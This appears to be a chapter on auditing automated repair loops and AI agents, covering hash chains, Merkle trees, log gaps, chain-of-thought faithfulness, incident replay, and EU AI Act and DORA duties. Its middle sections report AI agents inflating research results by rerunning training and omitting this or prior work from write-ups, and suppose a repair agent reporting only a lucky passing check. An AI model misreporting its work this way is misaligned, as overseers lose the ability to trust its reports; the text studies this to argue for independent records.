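A record is weak evidence if someone can rewrite it after an outage without being noticed. Cryptographers make such changes detectable with a *hash function* H, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing one letter produces a very different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

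In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The shop's log would work like this:

1. The log begins with an agreed starting value, h₀.
2. After the first restart, the software joins h₀ to record 1, hashes the result and stores it as h₁.
3. After the second restart, it joins h₁ to record 2 to produce h₂, and so on.
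4. An auditor later recomputes every hash from the records and compares them with the stored ones.

If someone edits record 2 to make it look as if a manager had approved the restart, the auditor's h₂ will differ from the stored one. The editor could replace the stored h₂, but h₃ was computed from the old value, so the mismatch would move to the next record in the chain.

Someone with full control of the log could recompute every later hash too, which takes seconds even for a million records. The shop therefore has to send its latest hash to somebody outside, such as an auditor, at regular intervals. Any later change to the records that hash covers would produce a hash that doesn't match the auditor's copy. If the shop sends a hash every hour, someone has at most an hour to change a new record unnoticed.

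Checking one old record against a chain is slow, because the auditor needs every later record up to the next hash held outside. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash remains. The shop sends this last hash, the *root*, to the auditor.

With eight records, an auditor who wants to check record 3 needs just three other hashes:

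1. She hashes record 3 and joins the result to the hash of record 4, which gives her the hash of that pair.
2. She joins this to the hash of records 1 and 2, which gives her the hash of the first four.
3. She joins this to the hash of records 5 to 8, which should give her the root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. She needs only about 20 hashes to prove that a record belongs to a log of a million records, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. That is 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. The shop could also show a supplier one repair record and its proof without disclosing the other records.

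### What a verified log can leave out

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the monitor read server four's memory but labelled it server three's, the record would be wrong from the start, and every hash would still match.

A hash chain also covers only what the software wrote down. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small, but a larger one would hardly change the hash chain's result. If two weeks were identical except that in one the loop made an extra restart and didn't record it, both logs would contain the same entries and hashes, so no examination of the log could tell the weeks apart.

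It is much easier to prove that a loop exceeded its limits than that it stayed within them. If a loop may perform only one restart a day without approval, an authentic record of a second restart that day, together with a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it, proves that the loop exceeded its authority. But even if a year of records contains no such restart, the loop may have performed one without recording it.

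To check the log for missing entries, the shop needs a source that the loop cannot edit. Each server's operating system records when a program starts. If it counts 341 starts in a year and the log contains 340 restarts, somebody has to explain the difference. For an AI agent, the broker that checks its commands keeps such a record, though it omits commands from engineers who log in to a server directly.

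Entries can also go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* asks whether a log stays complete and fast under real load, which matters here because systems often need repairs when they are overloaded. The shop could make the loop record each planned repair before starting it and the result afterwards. An entry without a result would then point to an interrupted repair. But if the loop must wait until the entry is safely stored, a log failure will also block repairs. A reasonable compromise is to let low-risk restarts go ahead with a temporary entry on the server itself while the log is down, and to block all other repairs.

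### An agent's own explanation

Investigators can use a conventional loop's rules and readings to explain what it did. An AI agent has no fixed rule for them to consult, but it can write a fluent account of its reasons, and a company might be tempted to keep that account as the record.

An explanation is *faithful* if it gives the reasons that actually led to the decision. Researchers often test this with hints. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a note that a Stanford professor favours a particular different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, reflects the hint's influence.

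Models acknowledge some kinds of hints far more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. If repair agents behave similarly, their explanations will be least complete when an outside influence helped them. An agent that restarted a server because of a stored note might cite only the memory-usage graph, and nobody would learn how much it relies on the note until the note is wrong.

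*Lie to Me* also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, though it covered only one type of hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, but its tests used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones companies now put on call. A model may also mention a hint that had no effect on it, so searching the text for mentions can mislead in both directions. The hint tests therefore don't give a rate of unfaithful explanations that the shop could apply to its agent, but they are a good reason not to assume that something had no influence just because the agent's explanation leaves it out.

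Evidence from longer tasks is more worrying. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that gave two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way of training language models. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the gain from a recent human invention, and Fable's produced no improvement. Both agents reported better results than these because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable wrote in its transcript that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

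The write-ups contained few false statements, but they described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, based its method on the human invention and searched the code for the invention's name, but didn't mention it in the write-up. Owen and Bye found this by comparing the write-ups with the transcripts and the results.

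This was one research task with a handful of models, and an agent under pressure to show a discovery may embellish more than an agent that restarts servers. But a repair agent could gain from the same omission. Suppose a failed repair has a 20 percent chance of passing a recovery check by luck. If the agent runs the check five times, it has a 67 percent chance of at least one pass, and if it reports only that pass, the repair looks successful. An audit record should therefore include every check, and the software that runs the checks should write the entries.

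An agent's explanation is still a useful guide to the record, especially if each claim links to a query, as in the brief from Kiro's agent. But an engineer also needs the full list of queries to check whether the agent ignored a result that contradicted its explanation.

### Replaying an incident

Running an agent again on the same evidence is another way to find out why it acted. *NovaFabric* (2026) argues that ordinary traces of agents' work are not good enough for an audit and describes a system that stores each run in a sealed capsule. The system can replay a capsule in one of four modes and compare the result with another run. It can also remove secrets under a signed statement, so that a company can give an outside auditor a copy to verify offline.

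Suppose the shop's agent has rolled back a release, and an engineer wants to know why. She runs the same version of the agent, with the same instructions and memory, in a closed environment where every query returns the stored answer. The agent rolls back the release in 18 of 20 replays. She then deletes the stored note that recommends a rollback when failures follow a release, and the agent rolls back in only 5 of 20. The note evidently caused most of the rollbacks, whether or not the agent's explanation mentioned it.

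Researchers test a model's explanations by changing its reasoning and measuring the effect on its answer. *Lie to Me* describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. Such experiments can confirm what an explanation only suggests might have influenced a decision.

Replay requires the original model. If the provider has retired it, running its successor on the old evidence tests only the successor. Even the original model may choose differently from run to run, so the engineer needs 20 runs instead of one. If the agent rolls back in only 2 of them, she learns that the actual decision to roll back was unusual, but not what caused it.

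A new run may also request data that the original did not. If an agent makes 12 queries, and each has a 95 percent chance of matching a stored one, the chance that all 12 match is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. In nearly half of the replays, the agent would request something that isn't in the capsule. Keeping all telemetry from around the incident reduces this problem, but it takes more storage and may preserve customers' data longer than the shop is allowed to.

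Some failures depend on when several programs act relative to each other. In the AWS outage, replaying the slow Enactor's check alone would have confirmed that its plan was the newest at that moment. To reproduce the outage, engineers would have had to replay both Enactors, the Planner and the clean-up in the right order. Replay also cannot show what would have happened on the live system if an agent had chosen another repair.

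For a loop with fixed rules, replay is usually exact. Version 14 of the shop's rules will restart server three every time it receives the readings of November 10. The replay confirms that the loop followed its rules but gives no information about the leak. The saved readings are more useful here, because an engineer can study them later if the repair is randomly sampled for diagnosis.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

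The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on *high-risk* AI systems. Three of its articles concern oversight and records:

- **Logging.** The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
- **Human oversight.** Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
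- **Keeping the logs.** Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance page, notes the same minimum for companies that use a system.

Article 12 sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. It prescribes no fields for other systems, so it does not specifically require their logs to include rejected alternatives or a way to undo an action. The six-month minimum is also short for some faults. If the shop kept records only that long, it would delete those of one December's restarts before the next December.

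These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, amended the Act. The rules for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028. The delay is partly because the standards companies need for compliance are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

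Most repair agents will probably stay outside these rules even then. A script that follows fixed instructions is unlikely to count as an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output. An AI agent clearly counts as one, but in critical infrastructure it is high-risk only if it is a *safety component*. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended definition ties a safety function to the purpose of preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property. Under the amending regulation, systems meant solely for automation, service efficiency or performance optimisation have no such function.

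Draft guidelines from the European Commission classify an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, adds that the rules apply only if the authorities have designated the operator as a critical entity, and that AI used purely for cybersecurity is outside this high-risk category. The cybersecurity exclusion would also cover most patching agents.

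An agent at an electricity company could be covered, because the draft classifies anomaly-detection software as high-risk when it is used to monitor grid stability or shutdown procedures. McCann FitzGerald also notes that systems already in use before December 2, 2027 are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear how this exemption would apply to a loop that rewrites its own rules a little at a time. The Act's separate definition of a substantial modification excludes changes the provider planned in its first assessment, an approach similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

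Where the Act does apply, Articles 12, 14 and 19 require records, as well as people who can understand and stop the system, but they do not require anyone to establish why a particular fault occurred or why a repair worked.

### Root causes under DORA

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have a stricter duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA makes no distinction between repairs by people, scripts and AI agents. According to Article 17, as given in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, firms must record all incidents in their computer systems and have procedures to ensure that root causes are "identified, documented and addressed", so that the incidents do not happen again. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, adds that firms should have methods for analysing significant or recurring incidents. FMA's *DORA*, from the Austrian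 regulator, likewise emphasises that firms must identify the causes of major incidents.

A firm must also report major incidents to its regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the contents and deadlines for an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report. The final report is due within a month of the last intermediate one, as reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*. A firm that cannot meet a deadline must tell the regulator without undue delay.

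The reporting form separates mitigation from removing the cause. It has separate fields for temporary measures and root causes, and the firm must also give the date and time when it addressed the root cause (Springlex, 2025). A bank that had restarted its servers could enter the restart as a temporary measure, but it could not give that date and time until somebody had found and fixed the leak.

DORA therefore comes much closer than the AI Act to requiring that firms understand what they repair. But a completed form can still contain a wrong diagnosis. If a bank's agent made the same mistake as the shop's and rolled back a harmless release, the bank could report the release as the root cause and the time of the rollback as the time it addressed the cause. No one reading the form would see the error until the next failure. The reports go to regulators, not to the public, so outsiders could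 not check them as they can the cloud companies' published reviews.

The duty also applies only after an incident, which DORA defines as an unplanned event that compromises a firm's systems and harms its data or services. If the shop were a bank, its nightly restart would not count as an incident, because the bank planned it and the service kept running. DORA would therefore not require the bank to look for the leak until customers could no longer pay.
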